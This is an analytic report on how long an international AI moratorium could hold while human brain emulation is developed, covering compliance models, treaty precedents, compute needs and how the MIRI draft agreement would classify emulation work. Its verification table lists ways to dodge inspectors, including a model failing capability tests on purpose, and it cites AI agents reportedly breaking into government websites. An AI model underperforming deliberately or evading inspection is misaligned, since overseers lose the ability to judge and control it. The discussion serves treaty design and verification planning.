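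Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but it gives no details, so it is weak evidence of a new commitment. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected.

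Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A moratorium aimed at brain emulation would have to keep working long after both leaders had left office.

### Why a pause might get harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how long compliance would remain in both governments' interest if they did agree to stop.

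In his main example, one country is six months ahead of the other. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, rather than six, because it gets about 81% of its early progress from the leader's ideas and has less to learn from them as the gap closes. The leader would therefore have up to twelve months to discover that the follower is cheating and resume development.

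If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But in Gan's example their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later goes faster. After one year of the pause, the country that is behind could secretly catch up in 8.6 months. After two years, it could do so in 5.7 months.

Inspectors have to deter cheating within that shrinking window. Gan assumes that they discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, so their chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the rival discovers the cheating and an open race follows. Cheating doesn't pay if

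e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which means that m has to be at least 0.383/w. As the window w gets shorter, the countries need more monitoring.

Monitoring at level m costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The minimum level needed to deter cheating reaches this maximum when the window is 6.9 months long, in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

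| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never worthwhile |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's secret programmes also get faster | 12.4 |
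| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never worthwhile |

Matching safety research makes complying more attractive because it makes the pause safer. With cheaper monitoring, the example ends at 31.8 months without cooperation breaking down. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and by then the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and says that the values he puts on survival and control are not based on evidence. He also assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it. In his example, a leader that waited until the scheduled restart would still reach the most advanced level first, so if only the final winner mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

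Other assumptions make the example too optimistic. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would have only about a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time. Under Gan's payoffs, that is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, although Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom he cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security.

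The governments' beliefs about AI matter too. If both thought, like Yudkowsky and Soares, that any superintelligence built now would kill everyone, neither would need much deterring from secretly building one. Gan's problem arises when governments think AI is dangerous enough to pause but the race is still worth winning. He also uses the much higher risks from the scenario behind his model, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With those risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible until month 6.1. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

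### What a cap on chips would change

Gan's proof that cooperation must eventually end depends on growing computing power. For a follower whose own research proceeds at a constant speed a, he gives the catch-up time as

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ,

where G is the gap in capability and δ is the share of it that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. With his values (δ = 0.106, G = 0.0585 and a = 0.0016) and no growth in chips, T is about 15 months and stays there. That is more than twice the 6.9 months the agreement needs. So a cap on chips, if it worked, would remove the deadline in his example, as long as the payoffs and the cost of monitoring didn't change.

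The cap would have to be very strict, though not perfect. By the same formula, the window shrinks to 6.9 months when the follower's own research is about 3.6 times as fast. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so that speedup would take about thirteen times as much computing power. To stay below that level for forty years, computing power could grow by at most 6.5% a year.

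Better algorithms would use up the same margin. If they count as extra computing power, they would do so in about 23 years even at about 1.12 times a year, the slow rate of progress that might continue under a research ban. So the limits on chips and research in the MIRI draft agreement would extend Gan's deadline a great deal, but perhaps not to forty years. Under the proposal to make only chips that can't train models, training capacity should fall as the old chips wore out. That would lengthen the window unless somebody was making or hiding training chips.

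### The odds of lasting forty years

Gan looks at only one way a moratorium could fail. Leaders could also lose interest, a new government could withdraw, or a war could end all cooperation. A simple way to account for every kind of failure is to assume a constant yearly risk of collapse, h. The chance that the moratorium lasts T years is then e^(−hT).

| Yearly risk of collapse | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 40 years | Lasts 70 years |
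|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| 2% | 67% | 55% | 45% | 25% |
| 5% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 3% |
| 10% | 14% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

A moratorium would need a yearly risk of ending below about 0.6% to have an 80% chance of lasting forty years. The real risk would vary from year to year, but the chance of lasting that long depends only on the total. For example, a moratorium with a 10% yearly risk for its first five years and 1% for the next 35 would have a 43% chance of lasting all forty. The risk might well fall as inspectors gained experience and companies found other business, though it might also rise as illicit training got cheaper.

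djbinder's 2026 memo uses the same model to ask how much it helps to finish emulation sooner. Finishing a short time Δ earlier makes a difference only if the moratorium would have collapsed in that interval. The chance of this is about

hΔe^(−hT),

which is greatest when h = 1/T. In other words, speeding up emulation helps most when the expected length of the moratorium equals the building time. A much stronger moratorium would probably have lasted long enough anyway, and a much weaker one would probably collapse before even the faster project finished.

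If emulation takes forty years, speeding it up helps most when the moratorium has a 2.5% risk of ending each year. Finishing a year earlier would then raise the chance of success by about 0.9 percentage points. Supporters could gain more by strengthening the moratorium. Reducing the yearly risk from 2.5% to 2% would raise the chance of it lasting forty years from 37% to 45%, the same gain as finishing emulation about eight years sooner.

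### Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and cloning

Past agreements are the best evidence about how large the yearly risk of governments abandoning a moratorium might be, though none is very similar to an AI moratorium. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970, and nearly every country belongs to it. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and have nuclear weapons (Israel doesn't officially admit it), and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty could survive these failures because one more nuclear power didn't end the world, but an AI moratorium might not survive even one secretly built superintelligence. The treaty also let the five established nuclear powers keep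 their weapons, whereas an AI moratorium would require the most from the United States and China, the countries with the most to gain by breaking it.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. The Soviet Union had helped to negotiate it, but secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected this, especially after an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. The treaty has lasted for half a century, but a great power violated it for much of its early life. Chip tracking and inspections should make an AI project of that size harder to hide. But the United States had given up biological weapons before the treaty partly because it saw little military use for them, and no government thinks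 that about AI.

Nobody is known to have cloned a human, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by 2018, and no binding worldwide treaty forbids it. Human cloning is the most successful of the three cases but probably the least relevant, because few people want a clone and a country that made one would gain no advantage over its rivals. The similar taboo against editing human embryos has failed once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. This violation was bad for the people involved, but it didn't make the taboo useless for everyone else.

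The halt in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958 is in some ways a closer precedent. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, after less than three years. The treaty of 1963 has lasted much longer, but it banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the three governments could keep improving their weapons by testing underground. An AI moratorium that stopped progress would be more like the 1958 halt.

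The United States and the Soviet Union signed one treaty on missile defences and another on medium-range missiles, and each lasted about thirty years before the United States withdrew. If an AI moratorium had a similar risk of collapse, about one in thirty each year, it would have about a one-in-four chance of lasting forty years. Two treaties are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that a yearly risk below 1% would be unusually low for an agreement between rivals that either side can leave.

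### A halt that lasts too long

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, raised the opposite worry in 2023. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end date, and thought this would probably do more harm than good.

Temporary bans can become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of a complete phase-out. Governments might extend an AI pause in the same way because nobody could prove that a new system was safe. If chips kept accumulating during the pause, lifting it might also cause a sudden jump in capability, which would make governments even more reluctant to lift it. A cap on chips would reduce both this problem and the one Gan describes.

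Barnett thinks keeping a pause for more than a few decades might take a global police state. A country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, and governments can't even stop each other from acting as tax havens. As training gets cheaper, they would have to watch more and more ordinary researchers and computers. He expects this would damage politics long after the ban ended. He considers it possible, but unlikely, that people would come to see a world without new technology as normal and never lift the ban.

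A moratorium would also forgo benefits that advanced AI might have brought, such as curing diseases or slowing ageing. About 60 million people die each year, so about 2.4 billion would die during a forty-year halt, or 30% of the number alive today. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, and only people alive now matter, the halt would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by about 30 percentage points to be worthwhile. The assumption about superintelligence is very generous, and anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a halt for a much smaller reduction.

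One reader replied to Barnett that a global police state is extremely unlikely, because governments would rather give up the pause than accept one. This is probably true, but it is bad for emulation, because a moratorium that needed such harsh enforcement would collapse. Another reader argued that a moratorium could let experts approve particular kinds of AI once they were clearly safe. Barnett answered that he would accept lasting rules against dangerous AI if anyone knew how to write them, but that a moratorium normally means not building the technology at all. The MIRI draft agreement falls between these positions, because existing models would stay in use and some of the benefits would continue.

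Barnett also thought the evidence for an AI catastrophe was too abstract to justify such drastic measures. He noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, and he thought advanced AI might well be more ethical than most people. Veja reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Australian and American government websites in 2026, which makes his view harder to believe. These incidents are the kind of evidence about real systems that he said was missing, though they don't prove that a catastrophe is likely.

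Making emulation the goal would partly answer Barnett's worry, because it gives the halt an endpoint that officials might recognize. But if emulation turned out to be impossible, they could wait forever. Supporters could guard against this by including deadlines for earlier steps in the treaty. For instance, if nobody had emulated a mouse brain after thirty years, members would have to vote again on whether to continue.

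## The computing power an emulation needs, and what caps on AI would allow

Even if governments kept a moratorium going for forty years, an emulated human would have to run on the kind of computers that the moratorium restricts. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs.

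### Counting the operations

A program that emulates a brain moves forward in small steps of time. At each step it recalculates the state of every neuron and every synapse, so the computing power it needs is

R = s(Na + Mb),

where s is the number of steps per second, N and M are the numbers of neurons and synapses, and a and b are the operations that each neuron and each synapse takes per step.

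In the more detailed of two cases that Zanichelli and colleagues analyse, each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and heavy use temporarily changes a synapse's strength. The model takes 10,000 steps per second, with about 345 operations for a neuron and 8 for a synapse. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, that gives

R = 10^4 × (8.6 × 10^10 × 345 + 1.7 × 10^14 × 8) ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

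Synapses account for 98% of this computing power, so using simpler neurons reduces the total very little. In his Asimov Press essay, Schons estimates that emulating a human brain would take about 10^19 FLOP/s even with the simplest model neurons.

Most of these calculations are unnecessary. A neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times per second on average, so at nearly every step nothing has happened at a given synapse. A better program would update a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating all the change since the previous spike at once. This takes about 100 operations per spike, instead of 80,000 per second. If neurons fire once per second, all the synapses together need only 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, while the neurons still need 3 × 10^17. After allowing for learning, faster firing and some inefficiency, a reasonable estimate for the total is 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

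Programmers have tested this shortcut only on much smaller networks, where the chips send each other far fewer messages. It also reduces only the computation for synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a very detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 instead of five, the neurons alone would need about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and most of the saving would disappear.

### Why memory sets the size

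An H100 reaches its advertised speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s only when it multiplies large blocks of numbers, which is most of the work in running a language model. A brain's wiring is too sparse and irregular for that, so an emulation would have to use the chip's ordinary circuits, which do about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second, or about twice as many at lower precision. At the higher rate, reaching 10^18 FLOP/s would take about 7,700 chips.

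The emulation would need more chips than that just to hold its data. Each synapse that can learn takes about 32 bytes to store its strength, its recent activity and the neuron it connects to. For 170 trillion synapses, that is 5.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Storing some of the numbers less precisely might reduce this to 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 3.5 petabytes would fill about 44,000 of them.

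Some estimates are as low as 10,000 chips because they assume builders can leave out the weakest synapses. Many synapses are very weak, and dropping 50–90% of them might make little difference to what the brain does. But nobody has tested this in a detailed brain model, and a model that omits most synapses may lack the accurate connectome that a minimal brain emulation requires. The likely range is therefore 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, and the upper end is safer for planning. I use 20,000 in the examples below.

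Schons also estimates about 20,000 chips, but for a model with much simpler neurons. The estimates agree because memory determines both. He adds that the chips would still spend most of their time moving data.

### How fast it could run

To keep up with a living brain, an emulation has to finish each step in 100 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes about 11 microseconds. On that many chips, the emulation could therefore never run more than about nine times as fast as a brain. The chips must also process the synapses and exchange spikes before the next step can begin. At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for that work.

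Even that may be optimistic. For every synapse a spike reaches, the chip must read and rewrite about 64 bytes. If builders drop half of the synapses and neurons fire once per second, the chips must move 5.4 petabytes per second. 20,000 H100s can move about 60 petabytes per second, but they might manage only 10–30% of that because the data is scattered across memory. The emulation would then run at about one to three times real time, and more slowly if its neurons fired more often.

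Adding chips would speed up an emulation only up to a point. With twice as many chips, each would have half as many neurons to update, but messages between them would take just as long. If an emulation ran at a hundred times real time, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. Such delays were the main reason the Fudan simulation ran so slowly. So Salamon's emulations, which think a thousand times faster than people, would need a different kind of machine.

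Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so an emulation on 20,000 of them would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. If it ran at one to five times real time, an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior expert's time.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that about 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to do the human brain's cognitive work, given the right software. That software could work very differently from a brain, but an emulation has to copy the neurons, which takes 300 to 1,000 times as much computing even after the savings above.

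If Carlsmith is right, a single H100 could do the thinking of a human once somebody had written the software. A secret project that found such software would therefore need very few chips, which makes a ban on engineered AI harder to enforce but doesn't help emulation.

### Three kinds of cap

The MIRI draft agreement limits AI training and the size of unmonitored clusters, and it allows the Executive Council to limit chip production. These limits would affect emulations of flies, mice and humans very differently.

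| Brain | H100s needed | Compared with the unmonitored limit of 16 | FLOP in a year of running | Time to reach the training ban of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | less than one | well below | 5 × 10^19 | 20,000 years |
| Mouse | about 20 | slightly above | 3 × 10^22 | 40 years |
| Human | 10,000–40,000 | about 600 to 2,500 times the limit | 3 × 10^25 | 12 days |

The last two columns assume that a human emulation needs 10^18 FLOP/s and that smaller brains need less, in proportion to their number of neurons. The last column matters only if running an emulation counts as training, which is a legal question.

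If it does, the training limit would stop human emulation, because running one for a year would use about 30 times as much computation as the ban allows. The emulation would also pass the lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, in less than three hours. Above that threshold, owners have to hand over saved copies of the model on request, which for an emulation would mean handing over a complete copy of a mind.

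The coalition's technical body could grant human emulation an exemption. Without one, researchers could still run fly emulations for as long as they liked and a mouse emulation for a mouse's natural lifespan, although the mouse emulation would pass the lower threshold after about five months.

Fitting a model to data also takes computation, because somebody has to adjust its parameters until it behaves like the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable general estimate of how much. If it took a thousand runs through ten minutes of recorded activity, a human emulation would use

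1,000 × 600 × 10^18 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is just under the ban. The number of runs is only a guess, and ten times as many would be well over it.

The limit on unmonitored clusters would allow emulation but subject it to inspection, because private owners could keep larger clusters in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues list every supercomputer as an example of a covered cluster, so no laboratory could run a human emulation without declaring its cluster. A laboratory emulating a mouse brain might be able to, because Schons estimates that a simple mouse model needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the draft's limit is 1.28 terabytes.

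A hidden human emulation would need a large site, probably one that intelligence agencies could find. Someone could try to use a small undeclared cluster by keeping most of the synapse data on disks. But the program would have to read all 3.5 petabytes about once for each second the emulation experiences, which would take almost ten hours at 100 gigabytes per second.

Inspection could still cause serious problems for emulations. If inspectors had the chips switched off, an emulation could resume later from a saved copy, but its continued existence would depend on the inspectors. If they reran a sample of the declared work, the emulation would have to live through the same hours twice.

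Slow cables between chips, meant to prevent large training runs, would hardly affect a chatbot, which might run on 8 to 16 chips, but an emulation has to pass signals among thousands of chips at every step. If each exchange took an extra millisecond, the emulation would run at less than a tenth of normal speed, though software that sent the signals in batches might recover some of that. Slow cables could therefore make human emulation impractical even if the coalition had no objection to it.

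### The price of a limit on chips

Scher and colleagues want any cap on chip production to allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth for approved uses. Emulation could continue under such a cap, but it would cost more because its builders would have to compete for chips with companies that run existing AI models. The 20,000 chips used for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a chatbot.

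At 2025 prices, 20,000 H100s cost about $625 million, before buildings and electricity. If they last five years, the owners have to replace 4,000 of them each year. A government could afford this for a few emulations, but probably not for thousands.

The ban on research into better chips might raise the price much more over time. If computing capacity per dollar kept growing by a factor of 1.3 a year for twenty years and fast memory got cheaper at the same rate, the cost of an emulation would fall from $40,000 an hour to about $210, roughly what a senior expert costs now. If chips stopped improving, it would still be $40,000 an hour after twenty or forty years. That price would keep the number of emulations small, which some supporters of a moratorium would probably welcome.

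A stricter production limit, like the proposed ten-year switch to chips that can't practically train new models, could stop emulation altogether. Such chips would probably lack the fast connections that an emulation needs. Once the older chips wore out, there might be no hardware left that could run an emulated human brain, even if the law allowed it. Supporters who want both this limit and emulation would have to ask for an exception before the factories changed over.

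### How many emulations existing chips could run

The forecasting project AI 2027 forecast global computing capacity equal to about 18 million H100s at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. If each human emulation needs 20,000 H100s, the 2026 capacity could run 2,000 emulations, provided it were used for nothing else. A more realistic share of 1% could run about 20, or between 10 and 40 given the uncertainty about memory. These figures assume that newer chips have as much memory relative to their speed as an H100.

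Today's chips would wear out long before anyone finished a human emulation, so these numbers apply only if a moratorium kept replacing the current stock. Twenty emulations running at one to three times normal speed would do about as much thinking as 20 to 60 people, far short of a new population of minds. They might still make a real difference in a field as small as alignment research if they were better at it than the living researchers.

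The same arithmetic makes some dangers of emulation look smaller. For example, a secret project staffed by 5,000 copies of one AI researcher would need 100 million H100s, and nobody could gather that many unnoticed while a cap on chips held. The danger would return if better chips or methods cut the hardware needed for each copy by a factor of a thousand, since the project would then need only 100,000 chips.

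Researchers might need more chips to develop an emulation than to run one. If they had to find the update rules by simulating the molecules inside synapses, a million simulations with present methods would take more than a million H100s a year, and possibly a hundred times as many. That is at least fifty times what a single emulation would use. A coalition that wanted to allow emulation would have to set aside chips for this stage as well, decades before a human emulation existed.

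### Chips built for brains

Engineers already build machines specifically for brain models. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, can hold 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2.6 kilowatts. It would take 75 of these machines to match a human brain's neuron count but about 1,330 to match its synapse count, so storage is again the main constraint. The 1,330 machines would use about 3.5 megawatts, whereas 20,000 H100s need about 26 megawatts with cooling. This comparison overstates Hala Point's advantage, because its neurons are much simpler and its synapses may not hold everything that an emulation needs to learn.

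The draft would probably cover hardware built specifically for emulations. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include emulations, so a chip designed to run them would probably count as an AI chip. Scher and colleagues would also include hardware that people could adapt for AI. A machine with few circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers might score low on the draft's measure of speed, but the draft also counts memory, and the memory an emulation needs would put the machine hundreds of times over the limit.

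The draft's definition of AI chips covers only those made with a manufacturing process of 28 nanometres or finer. The University of Manchester's SpiNNaker, a machine with a million processor cores for modelling up to a billion neurons, uses an older 130-nanometre process. Someone could build an emulation from chips like these, which the definition doesn't cover, but the machine would be enormous and easy to notice, and the coalition could amend the definition.

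The ban on designing more efficient AI chips is a bigger obstacle. Engineers could improve brain chips only if the coalition left their work unrestricted or classed it as controlled rather than prohibited research.

There is a fair case for allowing chips that can only pass spikes between neurons. They would be poor tools for training a language model, so inspectors would have less reason to worry about what else their owners might do with them. They would also reduce the cost of emulation without adding to the supply of general-purpose AI chips.

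But a brain chip would be an excellent tool for anyone who wanted to enlarge a copied mouse cortex and train it as an AI. A machine that used less electricity would be easier to hide, and a custom design might also run emulations much faster than ordinary chips can. The slow, expensive emulations that present hardware allows would be easier to supervise, so a cautious coalition would have good reason to delay building brain chips until it had some experience with the first few emulations.

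Hardware for studying molecules seems safer to build early. Zanichelli and colleagues mention Anton 3, a supercomputer made to simulate how atoms move. A similar machine for the chemistry of synapses could help researchers find the update rules and would probably be of little use for training AI.

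## Telling permitted emulation research from prohibited AI development

A laboratory with enough chips would still need the coalition to agree that its emulations weren't prohibited AI. The MIRI draft agreement has no rule about emulation, so the laboratory's lawyers would have to work from the agreement's general definitions, and some of that wording may not be deliberate. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law" and says they expect experts to rework the text.

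### Is an emulation AI, and does it train itself?

The draft's definition of AI seems to include emulated people. Scher and colleagues adapted it from an American bill on AI whistleblowers and call it "possibly too broad", since it shouldn't cover spellcheckers or image recognition. They keep it broad because, if a treaty prohibited only machine learning, researchers might look for another route to superintelligence that the wording didn't cover. A lawyer who argued that emulation falls outside the definition would be asking for that kind of loophole.

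The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Fitting a brain model to recordings counts as training under this definition, because a program adjusts the model's parameters until the model's activity matches the recordings. The definition doesn't make clear whether thousands of small fits, one for each type of neuron, count as a single run.

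It's less clear whether running an emulation counts as training it. Its synaptic strengths are parameters of a neural network, and they change with experience. The laboratory could argue that each synapse follows a local rule and doesn't optimise anything. An inspector could answer that the definition includes other learning methods, and that the synapses change so that the emulation can learn. The laboratory could avoid the argument by switching off the update rules, but then the emulation couldn't form lasting memories.

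If living does count as training, a human emulation would reach the threshold for the main training ban in twelve days. It might reach the lower limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP, in 28 hours. The draft defines post-training as any training after a model's first phase, which could include the life of an emulation already fitted to data. The commentary suggests that Scher and colleagues had only older AI models in mind, but the wording isn't limited to them.

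The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. A laboratory that ran a human emulation for a fortnight without permission would be presumed to have that aim, even if it only wanted to study memory. Other countries could then cite the violation to justify sabotage.

### Restricted research, approved techniques and exemptions

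The article on restricted research applies only to work that would materially advance toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Research for a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or scientific discovery, is allowed as long as it doesn't advance "general cognitive capabilities" toward superintelligence. Most scanning research would easily qualify for this exemption. A human emulation might not, because its builders want to reproduce general cognition.

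A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would decide which restricted work was controlled and which was prohibited. It would also answer researchers' questions, so the laboratory could ask for a ruling before starting work. If another country complained anyway, the laboratory's government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain what was going on.

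If an emulation's learning counts as training, the coalition would have to add the brain's update rules to its list of approved techniques. The list doesn't restrict who may use a technique, so approving the rules for an emulation laboratory could also approve them for every AI company with a monitored cluster. To prevent this, the coalition would need to limit the approval to a named project.

The coalition's technical body can also grant exemptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that its Director-General considers safe. An exemption can let a supervised training run exceed 10^24 FLOP, or make approval the default for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China could each veto an exemption. Exemptions are the most promising way for a human emulation to be permitted. A model used to study epilepsy could fairly be called medical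 technology, but an emulation of a healthy mathematician created to work on alignment could not.

Unless the exemption changed the reporting rules, the laboratory would have to show the technical body all of its training code and data. For a personal emulation, that would probably include the scan of the volunteer's brain, which would be the most detailed record anyone had ever made of a person. The draft restricts copying and disclosure, partly to protect health records, but foreign inspectors could still view the scan.

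### Yudkowsky's exemption for biology

In a 2023 TIME article, also on the EA Forum as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky described a possible exception for AIs that work purely on biological and biotechnological questions. Their developers couldn't use internet text as training data, and would have to stop before the systems began "talking or planning". He was prepared to drop the exception immediately if it complicated the negotiations.

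The exception combines a purpose, a restriction on data and a limit on ability. Neuron-tracing software meets all three conditions, as does a model that predicts a mouse's brain activity. A human emulation meets the condition on data, since its makers train it on scans and recordings. But a working one would break the limit on ability because it could talk and plan, which are among the first abilities its makers would test.

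Yudkowsky was probably not thinking of emulations when he wrote this, because he has separately named uploading as one way to make people smarter. He hoped the exception would help with human enhancement, but it would protect only the tools used to build an emulation, not the emulation itself. Dropping the exception would also hinder emulation research. Proofreading a human connectome already looks too expensive with today's tracing software, and without an exception nobody could train a much larger model to replace it.

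### Seven projects under the draft

| Project | What the answer turns on | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| A network that traces neurons in images | Whether its methods also improve general-purpose AI | Allowed |
| A model trained to predict mouse brain activity | The size of the training run | Free below 10^22 FLOP, with approval needed above |
| A network with a connectome's wiring that learns tasks | Whether the wiring makes training much more efficient | Unclear |
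| A fly emulation in a virtual body | Whether the coalition restricts connectomics | Allowed at first |
| A human emulation | Whether its own learning counts as training | Banned without an exemption |
| An emulation compressed into an ordinary neural network | The size of the run and how general the result is | Probably prohibited |
| An emulation edited to think better | Whether the edit is a step toward superintelligence | Probably prohibited |

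Tracing a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would mean processing 1.2 × 10^21 voxels, which would take more than 10^24 FLOP even at a thousand operations per voxel. The draft doesn't limit this total, because the project would be running a finished model rather than training one. The project would still need to keep its chips in a declared facility, and its developers might need permission if they invented a training method that also worked for language models.

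The model of mouse activity is a simulation that learns to match recordings, so it raises few questions apart from its size.

A connectome-based network is much harder to classify, because the same code might serve either purpose. Neuroscientists have given an artificial network the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion, to test how well the wiring explains what real neurons do. An AI developer could run nearly the same program with the wiring of a mouse's cortex, to test whether it learns faster than a transformer. If a neuroscientist's network turned out to learn ten times faster than expected, she would have done restricted research by accident. Scher and colleagues anticipate this, and would have each country set up a secure way to report and contain "inadvertent discoveries", so she would have to report her result through that system instead of publishing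 it.

The fly emulation is far below every limit on computing. Only the research rules could affect it, and only if the coalition later restricted connectomics. People might then be allowed to run the emulation but not to publish how the fly's synapses learn.

An inspector could recognise compression, or distillation, from the training code. But emulation researchers may also have good reasons to use it. If a detailed model of a neuron runs too slowly, they can train a small network to give the same outputs and use that instead. They could do the same for a column of cortex, and eventually for the whole cortex. By then the emulation would have become a simulation, and the draft has no rule for deciding when the work became prohibited.

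Editing an emulation by hand, for example by adding neurons, might involve no training, in which case the FLOP limits wouldn't apply. The coalition would then have to rely on the general duty not to do anything that materially advances toward superintelligence. Supporters who think ordinary experts can't solve alignment need improved emulations, but the draft is much easier to reconcile with faithful copies.

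### Ways of drawing the line

The coalition could write a rule specifically for emulation. The rule might define permitted work by its purpose, methods, or location, or by the model's capabilities or fidelity to a real brain.

| Rule based on | What an inspector could check | How someone could use it as cover |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research plans, funding, hiring and use of the results | Describe AI development as medicine or neuroscience |
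| Method | Training code and data | Use the brain's own update rules to train an AI |
| Fidelity | The model's wiring against the scan, and its activity against recordings | Build a faithful model, then enlarge a hidden copy |
| Capability | What the model can do in tests | Show inspectors a slow copy, or have it fail on purpose |
| Licensed facility | People, chips and data entering and leaving | Develop brain-inspired AI under the licence, or take the ideas elsewhere |

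Purpose is the weakest basis for a rule, because people can lie about it and honest researchers can build something dangerous by accident. The Biological Weapons Convention lets countries keep dangerous germs for peaceful purposes, and the Soviet Union ran much of its secret biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines. Scher and colleagues point out that a treaty banning lasers specifically designed to blind people doesn't try to stop anyone from making such a laser by accident. That is tolerable for lasers, but a superintelligence built by accident could be as dangerous as one built on purpose.

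Rules about method are easier to check because inspectors can read the code. They would work well for compression, which uses ordinary training, but poorly for edits that involve no training. They would also have to allow the update rules inside an emulation and forbid them everywhere else, which amounts to a rule about purpose.

A limit on capability could rule out emulation altogether. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would ban human-level AI as well as superintelligence, so a successful human emulation would violate the ban if emulations count as AI. The proposed treaty also prohibits possessing or using systems above its main threshold, so a laboratory couldn't keep a saved copy of an emulation that exceeded it. The MIRI draft agreement bans only superintelligence, so it would allow an emulated human mind running at human speed.

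One advantage of capability limits is that a faithful emulation's abilities are easier to predict than a new AI model's, because the emulation should be able to do roughly what the volunteer could. The coalition would also have to limit the emulation's speed and the number of copies, but inspectors can measure both if they control the computers.

Fidelity comes closest to what supporters of the plan want to protect, and it is a good test for a finished emulation. A rule that permitted only close copies of a scanned brain would allow a human emulation but exclude a compressed or edited one. An inspector could check much of this herself, although the field hasn't agreed on how close a copy has to be. But the rule would also forbid research that leads to an emulation, because research models are not close copies. A scientist who wants to know how mouse synapses learn has to build emulated mouse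 brains with the wrong learning rules and see how they fail. Each of these is a brain-like learning system that doesn't match any real brain.

A licensed facility would cover the research stage better. Inspectors wouldn't have to decide in advance which experiments were safe, because they could watch all of them. Scher and colleagues suggest placing auditors in projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research. In the earlier version, Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It*, the auditors come from an international authority, but in the newer draft the United States and China provide them. Under the newer draft, an emulation laboratory in France would have auditors from both countries in its offices, and each government might want the results for itself.

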